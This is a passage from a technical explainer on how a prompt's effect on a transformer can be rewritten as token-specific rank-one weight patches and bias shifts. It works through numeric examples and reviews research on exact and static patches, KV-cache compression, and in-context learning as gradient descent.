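The rank can also go up if you move the prompt into the weights piece by piece. Suppose that the prompt in the example has two pieces, and that with only the later one in place the MLP's input is $(1, 2)$. One patch takes the input from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$, and another takes it from there to $(3, 1)$. In the product form, each patch is a factor to the right of $W$:

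$$W\begin{pmatrix}1.4&0.8\\-0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.8&1.2\\0.2&1.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix again turns $(1, 1)$ into $(3, 2)$, but it differs from $W$ by a matrix of rank two.

Dherin and colleagues derive such a product for a prompt of any length, with one factor per token. They hope that the algebra of these factors, such as whether two of them can be swapped, could be the basis for a theory of prompt engineering. One obstacle is that each factor contains $a$ and $\delta$, which depend on the current token and on the rest of the prompt, so the same sentence gives different factors in different prompts. A theory would have to be based on something that these different factors have in common.

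### Attention without softmax

Without softmax, the patch splits into parts with separate origins. The context vector of a piece is then simply $\delta = W_C\,q$, where $W_C = \sum_i v_i\,k_i^{\mathsf T}$ is the matrix that the tokens of that piece write. Putting this into the formula gives

$$\Delta W = W\;W_C\;\frac{q\,a^{\mathsf T}}{\|a\|^2}.$$

The matrix $W$ comes from training, $W_C$ comes from the prompt, and the fraction comes from the current token.

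The matrix $W_C$ is where the patch meets the dual form, because a prompt can write the same matrix as training. The two context tokens that matched two training steps earlier give $\delta = (0.5, 3)$ for the query $(2, 1)$. With $W$ and $a$ as before, $W\delta = (0.5, 6)$ and the patch is

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\3&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The patched matrix turns $(1, 1)$ into $(1.5, 8)$, and the original one turns $a+\delta = (1.5, 4)$ into $(1.5, 8)$ too.

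The match with training applies to $W_C$, not to the whole patch. The patch uses $W_C$ only to compute the vector $W_C\,q$, which it then combines with $a$. Softmax removes even this separation, because no fixed matrix can take the place of $W_C$.

### The residual connection and the bias shift

So far the calculation has covered only the MLP. The residual connection also adds the MLP's input to the block's output, so the context changes $a$ to $a+\delta$ in two places. The weight patch corrects the one inside $\sigma$, but the residual term still lacks its $\delta$. Dherin and colleagues fix this by adding $\delta$ to the final bias $b_2$:

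$$a + W_2\,\sigma\big((W+\Delta W)a + b_1\big) + (b_2+\delta) = (a+\delta) + W_2\,\sigma\big(W(a+\delta) + b_1\big) + b_2 .$$

The right-hand side is exactly the output with the context.

To continue the example, let $W_2$ be the identity, let both biases be zero, and let $\sigma$ replace negative numbers with zero. With the context, the block's output is $(3, 1) + (3, 2) = (6, 3)$. Without it, the unpatched block gives $(1, 1) + (1, 2) = (2, 3)$. The weight patch alone raises this to $(1, 1) + (3, 2) = (4, 3)$, and adding the bias shift of $(2, 0)$ gives $(6, 3)$, the same output as with the context.

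Reproducing a prompt's effect on a standard transformer block takes more than a rank-one weight change. Part of the effect bypasses the MLP, and reproducing that part requires a second change outside the first weight matrix.

Both changes resemble existing techniques for altering a model's behaviour. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state, which has the same effect as a bias shift. ROME rewrites a single fact in a model by making a rank-one change to an MLP matrix. Dherin and colleagues suggest that these techniques act on the same mechanism that the model uses to adapt to its context. The shared form is weak evidence for this because any shift in the MLP's input could be written as a rank-one change, whatever its source. A token-patch is also specific to its token, whereas ROME applies the same edit to every token.

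### From one block to a whole network

The argument extends to a stack of blocks by induction. The first block receives the same token vector $x$ whether or not there is a context. With its weight patch and bias shift, it produces the same output without the context as the original block does with it. The second block therefore receives the same vector in both cases, so the single-block result applies to it, and to each later block in turn. The proof by Dherin and colleagues requires $a$ to be non-zero in every block.

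The patches have to be computed in block order. For the second block, $a$ is the vector that enters the MLP when the token's input includes the context's effect from the first block but the context is absent from the second. Taking $a$ from a run of the unpatched model without the prompt would generally give the wrong patches for blocks above the first. A ten-block network needs ten rank-one matrices and ten bias shifts for each token.

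Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-block transformer with 32 numbers per token vector and eight attention heads, which they trained to do linear regression from its prompt. Each prompt contained example pairs of an input (two numbers) and an output (one number), followed by a new input whose output the model had to predict. All the pairs in a prompt followed the same linear rule, but the rule changed from prompt to prompt. They compared the model given the full prompt with the patched model given only the new input. Over 100 test tasks, the outputs of the intermediate blocks agreed to about $10^{-6}$, roughly the rounding error expected in 32-bit arithmetic.

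The equality is algebraic, so it would also hold in a network with random weights. The experiment confirms that the formulas and the code are right, but it doesn't provide separate evidence about how the model solves the regression task.

### Normalisation before the MLP

Dherin and colleagues describe their block as pre-norm, meaning that it normalises vectors before attention and before the MLP. But the formulas in their paper normalise after each addition, as the original transformer did. Most current language models are pre-norm, and Innocenti and Achour (2025) derived the patch for that design in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*.

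In a pre-norm block, the MLP receives a normalised copy of $a$, while the residual connection carries $a$ itself. Let $z$ be the normalised vector without the context and $z_C$ the normalised vector with it. Then the two changes are

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(z_C - z)\,z^{\mathsf T}}{\|z\|^2}, \qquad \Delta b_2 = \delta .$$

The weight patch now depends on the difference between the normalised vectors, while the bias shift still equals the context vector.

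RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. In the example, $a = (1, 1)$ already has a root mean square of one, so $z = (1, 1)$. With the context, $(3, 1)$ becomes $z_C = (1.34, 0.45)$. The weight patch is then

$$\Delta W \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.17&0.17\\-0.55&-0.55\end{pmatrix},$$

and both routes give $(1.34, 0.89)$. The context vector $(2, 0)$ leaves the second entry alone, yet the second row of the patch is now the larger one. This happens because normalisation shrinks the second entry when the first one grows.

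Innocenti and Achour also extended the result to blocks above the first and to every position in the prompt. Their formula for an earlier position starts from the vector of the last token, run without context, and patches the weights so that the block outputs what it would have output for the earlier token. The patch has to make up for the difference between two unrelated tokens as well as for the missing context. The algebra is correct, but the equality is easy to obtain, because a rank-one change can turn the layer's response to any non-zero vector into its response to any other. A more natural way to cover earlier positions is to apply the original theorem directly to each token, since the mask hides later tokens and every token is therefore the last one of its own shorter prompt.

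They tested the formulas on regression prompts with a five-block transformer, and the patched and original outputs matched closely in every block. This also held for pre-norm blocks, although they found those models harder to train well on the regression. They had not tested a model trained on language, and their result covers only the generation of a single token.

### Gated MLPs, missing biases and mixtures of experts

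Many current models have no bias in the MLP, so the bias shift can't be applied to them. Some have a gated MLP, whose first layer has two matrices, or many alternative MLPs in one block. To cover these designs, Goldwaser and colleagues asked which general properties a block needs for an exact patch to exist.

They write the block as

$$\text{output} = a + g(f(a)),$$

where $f$ is the inner part of the MLP and $g$ the outer part, each with its own parameters. The part $f$ is *input-controllable* if, for any change from one non-zero input to another, some change in its parameters has the same effect as the change in input. The part $g$ is *output-controllable* if, for a fixed non-zero input, you can shift its output by any vector you like by changing its parameters.

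If $f$ and $g$ have these properties and the vectors involved are non-zero, an exact patch exists. The patch first changes the parameters of $f$ so that the output of $f$ without the context equals its original output with the context. It then changes the parameters of $g$ so that the output of $g$ shifts by $\delta$, which makes up for the residual connection. The weight patch and the bias shift are the simplest case of these two steps.

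A layer that begins with one or more weight matrices is input-controllable, because each matrix can have its own token-patch. This includes gated MLPs, which begin with two. If both matrices produce the same vectors without the context as they did with it, the rest of the layer's computation is also the same.

For the outer part, Goldwaser and colleagues give a separate solution for each design. In the table, $h$ is the vector that enters the component, after the changes to the inner part:

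| Outer part of the MLP | Change that shifts its output by $\delta$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final bias | Add $\delta$ to the bias | Original transformer |
| Final matrix without a bias | Add $\delta\,h^{\mathsf T}/\lVert h\rVert^2$ to the matrix | Llama |
| Scale vector after a normalisation | Add $\delta$ divided by $h$, entry by entry, to the scale | Gemma |
| Mixture of experts | Shift the output of each active expert by $\delta/S$ | Mixtral |

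The solution for a final matrix without a bias is another rank-one change. In the example, the vector that enters $W_2$ is $h = (3, 2)$, with a squared length of 13. The change to $W_2$ is therefore

$$\Delta W_2 = \frac{1}{13}\begin{pmatrix}6&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplied by $(3, 2)$, it gives $(2, 0)$, the missing shift. The block again outputs $(6, 3)$.

A mixture of experts has several MLPs side by side in one block. A router picks a few of them for each token and gives each a weight. If the weights of the active experts add up to $S$, shifting each expert's output by $\delta/S$ shifts the total by $\delta$. The router takes the same input vector as the experts, so removing the context could also change which experts are active. But routers normally begin with a weight matrix too, and that matrix can have its own token-patch.

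Some models, such as GPT-J, run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same token vector and add the results. The MLP's input then contains nothing new from the block's own attention, so its first matrix needs no patch, and the outer part has to absorb the whole context vector. The standard block needs the patch because its layout feeds attention's output into the MLP.

### A design in which the patch fails

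An exact patch is not always possible. Suppose a block's MLP ends with RMSNorm and a patch cannot change the scale vector that follows. RMSNorm gives every output the same root mean square, so with two entries and a scale of one, every output has length $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. If the MLP's output with the context was $(1, 1)$ and the residual connection is missing $\delta = (2, 0)$, the patched MLP would have to output $(3, 1)$, which has length 3.16. No change to the earlier weights can achieve this, because the normalisation undoes any change in length.

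Goldwaser and colleagues prove the general version by showing that the MLP's output can change by at most $2\sqrt d\,m_{\max}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector and $m_{\max}$ is the size of the scale vector's largest entry. Attention has no such limit, so a patch can never match a large enough context vector. It usually can't match smaller ones either, as the example shows, because the new output has to have exactly the right length. The researchers say that no real-world architecture has this design. Gemma normalises after the MLP, but a patch can change its learned scale vector.

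### Tests on Gemma and Falcon

To patch a whole model, Goldwaser and colleagues first run the original model on the token with the full context and record the vectors in each block. They then run the model on the token without the context, using the recorded vectors to compute the changes to each block before moving up to the next.

They tested this on the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. At each step, they checked whether the original model with the prompt and the patched model without it had the same most probable token. They also compared the full probability distributions.

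In float32, which has about seven significant digits, the two models chose the same token every time, and their distributions were almost identical. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens. The disagreements came from the scale vector. To compute the change in scale, the patch divides each entry of $\delta$ by the matching entry of the MLP's normalised output, and some of those entries are close to zero. If the shift is 2 and the output is 0.001, the scale has to change by 2,000, which magnifies small rounding errors elsewhere.

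A more stable variant makes most of the adjustment through the MLP's last matrix. It finds the vector that comes closest to the desired output after the block normalises and scales it, then makes a rank-one change to the last matrix so that it outputs this vector. The change to the scale vector then only has to correct the small remaining error. With this variant, agreement in bfloat16 rose to 100%. Falcon-7B, an open model without normalisation after the MLP, reached 100% in bfloat16 with the simple method.

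The text experiments used five short writing prompts, including one for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot and one for an explanation of a computer bug that a medieval peasant could follow. A further test gave a four-billion-weight Gemma model an image as part of its context, and the patched model matched there as well. Because the equality is already proven, the tests only had to check how much error rounding introduces, so the small sample matters less than it would for a claim about behaviour. Longer prompts could still cause numerical errors that these tests would have missed.

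The patched model also reproduces the original model's mistakes. One prompt was a request for exactly 20 words on the meaning of life without the letter "e". Both models failed to follow the constraint.

Goldwaser and colleagues also tried patching only the upper blocks. The lower blocks then run without the context, and the first patched block has to make up the whole difference. In theory, patching the last block alone is enough. In practice, that caused numerical errors, but patching a few blocks at the top gave nearly full accuracy. Because the researcher can choose to put the same prompt into every block or only the top few, the patches don't show where in the network the prompt has its effect.

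In all these tests, the procedure computed new patches for every token. To compute them, it must first run the original model with the full prompt, which already produces the answer that the patches reproduce. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore present the patches as a description of what the context does to each token, not as a way to run the model with less computation.

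## Why the equivalent change differs for every token, and what a fixed one loses

Training leaves one matrix that a layer applies to every input, but a prompt generally doesn't correspond to any single matrix. The formula for the token-patch contains $a$ and $\delta$, which are both specific to the token the model is processing, so the same prompt amounts to a different weight change for each token in the user's question and in the answer.

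A gradient step and a token-patch both change the weights by an outer product, but the vector on the right is a training input in the gradient step and $a$ in the token-patch. Because $a$ comes from the same token whose output the patch has to reproduce, the patch resembles a training step on a test input whose target output is already known.

### Three tokens in one context

In the running example, the layer has the matrix $W$ with 1 and 2 on the diagonal. Call the token from that example token 1. It has $a_1 = (1, 1)$, the context shifts it by $\delta_1 = (2, 0)$, and its patch is

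$$\Delta W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The model now processes token 2 in the same context, with $a_2 = (1, -1)$ and $\delta_2 = (0, 1)$. A single context token with value $(4, 1)$ can cause both shifts. Token 1 gave it half of its attention. If token 2 has the value $(4, -3)$ and gives it a quarter, token 2's shift is $0.25\,\big((4, 1) - (4, -3)\big) = (0, 1)$.

With the context, the layer turns token 2 into $W(1, 0) = (1, 0)$. Token 1's patch leaves it at $(1, -2)$, the output without any context, because $a_2$ is at right angles to $a_1$. Token 2 needs its own patch, and in this case the two patches can simply be added:

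$$\Delta W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W_1+\Delta W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the sum to $W$ reproduces the context's effect on both tokens, turning $(1, 1)$ into $(3, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. The sum has rank two.

Token 3 has $a_3 = (1, 0)$ and gives the context practically no attention, so the context doesn't shift it. The layer should still output $(1, 0)$, but with the combined patch it outputs $(2, 1)$. No fixed matrix can be correct for all three tokens, because $a_3$ is the average of $a_1$ and $a_2$. A matrix maps the average of two inputs to the average of their outputs, so any matrix that is correct for tokens 1 and 2 outputs $(2, 1)$ for token 3. Changing the bias $b_1$ as well would not help, since the map still preserves averages when a constant is added. A fixed final bias also fails, because the tokens need shifts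 of $(2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and it can supply only one of them.

In a model with $d$ numbers per vector, one matrix can give the exact output for up to $d$ tokens, provided that none of their vectors is a weighted sum of the others. Once there are $d$ such vectors, every further vector is a weighted sum of them, so the matrix's output for it is already determined. Softmax attention gives no reason to expect that output to match the true one. Dherin and colleagues write that the update's dependence on the token suggests that no fixed update can represent a context exactly in a general transformer block.

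"Rank one" therefore describes a prompt's effect on one token. Innocenti and Achour stack the patches for all positions of a prompt into one tall matrix and prove that it also has rank one. This holds only because their formula starts every position from the last token's vector, so all the patches share the same right-hand vector. If each token keeps its own vector, the rank goes up. Stacking the patches of tokens 1 and 2 gives a matrix of rank two.

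### Exact conversion in attention without softmax

Without softmax, the shift is $W_C\,q$, and the matrix $W_C$ is the same for every token. The MLP can't use this matrix directly because it receives $a$, not the query $q$. A fixed change that works for all tokens has to go into the attention layer, where $q$ is available. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) worked out how to make this change in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*.

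They first asked whether new key and value matrices could absorb the prompt. If the text after the prompt has the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the new matrices $W_k'$ and $W_v'$ would have to satisfy

$$W_v'\Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^{\mathsf T}\Big)W_k'^{\mathsf T} = W_v\Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^{\mathsf T}\Big)W_k^{\mathsf T} + W_C$$

for every possible text. If all the vectors are zero, the left-hand side is zero and the right-hand side is $W_C$, so this fails for any prompt that has an effect. A text made of zero vectors is an odd test case, but scaling leads to the same conclusion. Doubling all the vectors multiplies the left-hand side and the first term on the right by four, while $W_C$ stays as it was. Chen and colleagues looked for restrictions on the inputs that would rescue the idea. They concluded that it might work under very specific circumstances, which real applications are unlikely to meet.

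Their solution is to give the layer a new parameter, a constant matrix $B$ that they call a bias:

$$\text{output} = \Big(B + \sum_i v_i\,k_i^{\mathsf T}\Big)\,q .$$

Setting $B = W_C$ reproduces the prompt's effect for every query and every later text. In the earlier example with two context tokens, $B$ is the matrix that the two training steps produced. It gives $(0.5, 3)$ for the query $(2, 1)$, as before, and $(1, 0)$ for the query $(1, -1)$, as attention over the two tokens would.

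A second theorem covers linearised attention more generally, where a feature map replaces softmax and the layer divides by a normalising term, so the layer needs a second bias for the denominator. The theorem assumes that tokens attend only to earlier ones. Otherwise the user's text would change the prompt's vectors in the upper layers, and a conversion made for one text would be wrong for another. It also assumes that the normalising term splits into a part from the prompt and a part from the rest. A third assumption, that the model encodes relative rather than absolute positions, mainly keeps the method simple.

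The stored matrices make up about 1% of the model's parameters. Whether to call them "weights" is partly a matter of taste because, as Chen and colleagues point out, adding the biases is equivalent to starting the matrix that the model carries from token to token at a nonzero value. So the conversion saves the model's state after reading the prompt and loads it at the start of each new text.

Chen and colleagues' proof that exact conversion is impossible covers only the key and value matrices of attention without softmax, for unrestricted inputs. For softmax attention, they say that they cannot achieve exact conversion and list it as a possible direction for research. Dherin and colleagues describe the paper more broadly, as proving that exact conversion is impossible for standard architectures.

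Their tests confirm the algebra. On linear-attention models of several sizes, the converted model's output scores differed from the prompted model's by less than five parts in a million. They also trained a 12-layer model on sequences of upper- and lower-case letters. In each sequence, five trigger letters each had a fixed successor, chosen at random for that sequence, so the model could learn the successors only from the context. It predicted them correctly 99.95% of the time with the prompt, 2.23% without it (guessing among 52 letters gives 1.9%), and 99.95% after conversion.

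For GPT-2, which uses softmax, the researchers approximated the prompt's contribution with random features. Removing the prompt changed the output scores by 16.56%, while replacing it with the converted biases changed them by 9.17%, so the conversion recovered a little under half of the prompt's effect by this measure. In one example, the prompt stated that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, and the text went on "He is the CEO of". The prompted and converted models both continued with Microsoft, but the original model without the prompt named a cryptocurrency exchange. The researchers say the approximate conversion may not be good enough for real applications.

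### The best fixed patch

For softmax models, a fixed patch has to be a compromise. The static patch, which Dherin and colleagues call a "thought patch", is the single matrix $M$ that comes closest to the right result over a set of example tokens:

$$\min_M\;\sum_i \big\|M a_i - W\delta_i\big\|^2 .$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$M = \Big(\sum_i (W\delta_i)\,a_i^{\mathsf T}\Big)\,Z^{-1},\qquad Z=\sum_i a_i a_i^{\mathsf T},$$

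and the solution is unique if the vectors $a_i$ span the whole space, because only then does $Z$ have an inverse. For tokens 1, 2 and 3,

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}Z^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.67&1\\0.67&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Token | Output with the context | Output with the static patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (2.67, 1.67) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0.67, −0.33) |
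| 3 | (1, 0) | (1.67, 0.67) |

The earlier combined patch was exact for two tokens but had a squared error of 2 on token 3. The static patch is slightly wrong for all three, with a total squared error of 1.33.

Ten short texts, by contrast, rarely contain enough different vectors to span a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Many matrices then fit all the examples perfectly but give different outputs for vectors outside the examples' span. A common remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the size of $M$.

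Dherin and colleagues tested the static patch on a one-block transformer trained for linear regression. They kept the prompt fixed, fitted the patch on between 1 and 100 queries, and measured the error on 100 others. A patch fitted on one or two queries was accurate only for those queries. As the number of fitted queries grew, the gap in error between fitted and new queries narrowed, and the patched model's outputs approached those of the prompted model. Language is a harder test, because every query in this experiment involved the same linear rule.

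### Static patches in Gemma

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, built static patches for the one-billion-weight Gemma 3. They ran the model on a few example inputs, with and without an instruction, and recorded the difference the instruction made in each block. Both runs included the answer in the text so that the vectors lined up token by token. They then used a least-squares fit to find the changes to the two input matrices of the gated MLP. They set the bias shift to the average of the context vectors over the examples and, because Gemma has no biases, built it into the MLP's last matrix. For some tasks they repeated this in small steps, which looks much like training, except that the targets are the model's own activations under the prompt.

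Researchers in activation steering often compute a steering vector by averaging the difference between activations with and without some instruction. Mazzawi and colleagues note that the average has the smallest squared error of any fixed vector, which gives a reason for this practice. The average still leaves out whatever differs from token to token.

| Task | With the prompt | With the patch and no prompt |
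|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three one-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Rewriting toxic comments: share still toxic | 6.7% | 6.22% |
| Rewriting toxic comments: similarity to reference rewrites | 68.09 | 62.16 |
| French words into English: similarity score | 97.37% | 92.74% |
| Spanish words into English: similarity score | 98.4% | 94.99% |
| Country to capital or the reverse | 79.0% | 47.6% |
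| Recalling 32 new facts | 100% | 91% |

The patches for arithmetic and for toxic comments needed only ten examples. Before rewriting, 90.53% of the comments were toxic, so the patch carried over nearly all of the instruction's effect on toxicity. It did less well on the instruction's other requirement, to keep the meaning. Its rewrites were less similar to the reference versions than the prompted model's were. On capitals, the patch lost about two fifths of the correct answers, even though the capitals were already in Gemma's weights and the patch only had to convey what to do.

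The new facts were made-up dictionary entries, each pairing a key with a word to recall. The patched model recalled every word from dictionaries of up to four entries, 99% with eight entries, 98% with 16 and 91% with 32. These questions used the same phrasing as during fitting, such as "the value of" an entry "is". When the researchers rephrased them, for example as "what value corresponds to key", accuracy fell to 83.3% with four entries, 53.0% with 16 and 42.7% with 32. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and suggest tuning the ridge penalty. The fit did not include the vectors that a new phrasing produces, so the patch may not work on them.

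The patches for the two largest dictionaries were also far from rank one. The researchers had to simplify them by keeping 40 components of each matrix.

### Fixed edits and changes of wording

Skianis and Likas tested the formula more harshly by building a fixed rank-one patch for Qwen2.5-0.5B from the result of Dherin and colleagues, choosing only the layer and the strength to suit each task. The patch averaged 13% on their six tasks, against 89% for the prompt with 16 examples. It reached 59% on capitals, about 10% on antonyms and past tenses, and zero on French and both arithmetic tasks. This is one simple implementation, and a more careful fit might do better. However, a rank-one change they found by gradient descent scored 88%, so a rank-one matrix can store each of these tasks in a form that works for many inputs, but the token-patch formula isn't a way to find that matrix.

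Even good fixed edits were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In the main experiments, frontier AI models inspected the small model's weights and overwrote some directly, without gradient descent. Completed edits by Claude Fable 5.1, one of these models, averaged 88.5% accuracy with no examples in the prompt. Their accuracy fell to 13% on the question-and-answer wording, where Skianis and Likas had measured 48% for rank-one fine-tuning. Many of the edits relied on a few MLP units that respond to the prompt's format, and a different format doesn't activate those units.

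The researchers then showed the editing model four wordings and told it that it would be scored on average accuracy across all four. Over 18 runs, that average rose from 32% to 78%, compared with 88% for the prompt. Accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the typical edit grew to 8.7 million weights, nearly 2% of the model. Much of the sensitivity to wording therefore came from the editing model's objective. But covering more inputs with one fixed change reduced accuracy on the original ones, as it did for the three tokens.

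### A patch next to a shortened cache

A fixed patch can also support a context instead of replacing it. Deployed models keep the keys and values of the context tokens in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for each new token. For long documents the cache becomes very large, and compression methods discard most of it. *PatchKV* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a static patch to make up for what compression loses.

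They compute one patch per document and block, and apply it to the MLP's last matrix $W_2$. Let $h$ be the vector that enters $W_2$ and $a$ the vector on the residual connection when the model has the full cache, and let $\tilde h$ and $\tilde a$ be the same vectors with the compressed cache. The block's output is the same in both cases if

$$\Delta W_2\,\tilde h = W_2\,(h-\tilde h) + (a-\tilde a).$$

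One matrix thus has to correct both the MLP and the residual connection. Lee and colleagues fit this matrix to many tokens by ridge regression, working upwards through the blocks. They don't know the user's questions in advance, so they fit the patches on text derived from the document. In one version, the model processes a request to repeat the document, followed by the document. In another, it answers general requests, such as to collect all the key facts. Computing the patches took about 85 seconds per document in one comparison. After that, the patched model runs at the same speed as the unpatched one.

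The patches helped most when the compressed cache was between 2% and 10% of its full size. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the patched Qwen2.5-7B-1M kept up to 73% of its full-cache accuracy with no cache, when the passage reached the model only through its weights. The unpatched model scored close to zero without a cache. With one of the two compression methods, accuracy on long retrieval tasks was zero with or without a patch, and the researchers switched to shorter versions for their main comparison.

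They also measured perplexity on the correct SQuAD answers, which shows how uncertain the model is at each token. With the full cache, perplexity was 8.79, which corresponds to choosing evenly among about nine tokens.

| Share of cache kept | No patch | Patch fitted on repeating the passage | Patch fitted on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.16 | 12.24 | 17.01 |
| 10% | 17.16 | 14.03 | 16.51 |
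| 5% | 123.36 | 21.08 | 18.90 |
| 2% | 180.63 | 32.82 | 28.34 |

On the calibration text used to fit them, the repetition-based patches lowered perplexity to 1.00 at every cache size, the same as with the full cache. On the real questions, every patch improved the results, but none matched the full cache. The patches generalise, but a perfect fit on the calibration text is a poor predictor of how well.

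A patch also depends on what remains in the context. Lee and colleagues discarded 80% of the cache, split the rest at random into halves A and B, and fitted a patch for each half. Half A scored 54.95 on SQuAD without a patch, 85.39 with its own patch, and only 65.63 with the patch for half B. The results for half B were similar. This fits the theory, since $a$ and $\delta$ change when the remaining context changes. A patch fitted to one shortened cache of a document therefore works less well with a different shortened cache of the same document.

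### A whole prompt in one vector

Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, compressed the prompt even further but kept the result in the context. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an instruction and combined the token vectors from layer 12 into a weighted sum, using a small trained network to compute the weights. They inserted this one vector at layer 2 in place of a dummy token before the query.

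On new instructions for the eight kinds of task used to train the small network, accuracy was 85.35%, compared with 86.92% with the full instruction. On three other kinds of task (chemical elements, adding tuples, and translating French into English), accuracy was 63.01%, compared with 94.95% with the full instruction. The model scored 18.45% on those three with the dummy token alone.

Although the vector is fixed, it can shift each later token differently, because each token attends to it with its own query. A fixed weight change in the MLP can't do this. The drop on unfamiliar tasks therefore has a different cause from the failure on token 3. Either one vector is too small to hold some instructions, or the small network didn't learn to summarise kinds of instruction it never saw in training. We can't tell which from the accuracy figures alone.

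## Whether the implicit update amounts to learning

A single fixed patch usually only approximates a prompt's effect, but the exact patch for each token might still reflect a learning process. On the strongest reading of the two equivalences, a model that reads examples in a prompt fine-tunes itself by computing an error from the examples and taking a gradient step to reduce it, then answers with the improved weights. If that is right, much of what researchers know about training, such as how many examples it needs and how it generalises, should also apply to prompts.

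Researchers have used "gradient descent" to describe two different claims. The first is that the frozen network simulates training a separate, much smaller model and stores that model's predictions in its token vectors. The second is that the prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the network itself. The evidence for the first claim is much better, at least in networks trained specifically for regression.

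### Attention weights that perform a gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down attention weights that carry out such a simulation. The small model is a linear layer with initial weights $W_0$, and the prompt contains $N$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a target $y_i$. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the small model's weights by

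$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each context token holds one example, with the input and target stacked into one vector $(x_i, y_i)$. The query and key matrices keep the input part and set the rest to zero, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^{\mathsf T}x_j$. The value matrix computes the small model's prediction error, $v_i = (0,\; W_0x_i - y_i)$. Softmax-free attention, followed by multiplication by $\eta/N$, then adds to token $j$ the vector

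$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (x_i^{\mathsf T}x_j)\,(0,\; W_0x_i - y_i) = (0,\; -\Delta W\,x_j).$$

The test token starts as $(x, -W_0x)$, so its second part becomes $-(W_0+\Delta W)x$. Flipping the sign gives the small model's prediction after one training step.

For example, take the two training examples used earlier, with inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ and targets $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. Let $W_0 = 0$ and $\eta/N = 0.5$. The values are then minus the targets, and the test input $(2, 1)$ has scores of 2 and 3. The second part of the test token becomes

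$$0.5\,\big(2\,(-2, 0) + 3\,(0, -2)\big) = (-2, -3).$$

Flipping the sign gives $(2, 3)$, the same output as training on both examples in one batch.

The layer updates the example tokens too. It subtracts $\Delta W\,x_j$ from each target, which leaves the part that the small model does not yet fit. The first target changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(1, -1)$. A second layer with the same weights can therefore take a second step, which moves the test prediction to $(1.5, 2)$. The linear rule that exactly fits both examples predicts $(2, 2)$.

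In this construction, the values are true error signals, and they shrink as the predictions improve. But the layer does this only with the right weights. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) makes this point generally, noting that a transformer can implement many algorithms, but only with specific weights, and that whether training finds those weights is a separate question.

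In small regression models, the implicit update does amount to learning. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single softmax-free attention layer on random linear regression tasks with ten examples each, never repeating a task. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched those constructed to perform one step of gradient descent. A layer that averaged the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either. When inputs were larger than those in training, errors grew quickly for both the trained layer and gradient descent.

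The match is looser for more realistic networks. Five trained layers did better than five steps of plain gradient descent, which matched them only when the researchers also transformed the inputs at each step. A single softmax layer could not match gradient descent. Ordinary text also doesn't put each input and its target in the same token. An earlier attention layer can copy them together, and a two-layer network learned to do this, but it took about ten times as long to train. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

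### GPT models and their fine-tuned versions

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes the larger claim that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning of the language model itself. The paper drops the softmax, so the examples in the prompt add a matrix to the attention layer, and it calls the values "meta-gradients". Ren and Liu describe this as "more of a formal resemblance", because the comparison specifies neither a loss nor the training data. Von Oswald and colleagues chose the value matrix in their regression construction so that the values would be errors, but the algebra doesn't require the values in a GPT model to be errors.

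Dai and colleagues' case therefore depends on their experiments, which tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text classification datasets. They either put up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the key and value matrices on the same examples in the same order, with one gradient step per example. With the prompt, the smaller model also got right 86% of the test items that fine-tuning had corrected. The two methods changed the attention outputs in slightly similar directions. The cosine similarity between their changes, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, averaged 0.19, compared with about zero for random changes.

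The overlap in correct answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning. On SST2, a dataset of sentences labeled positive or negative, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the prompt. A method that gets nearly every item right will also correctly answer most of the items that another method fixes.

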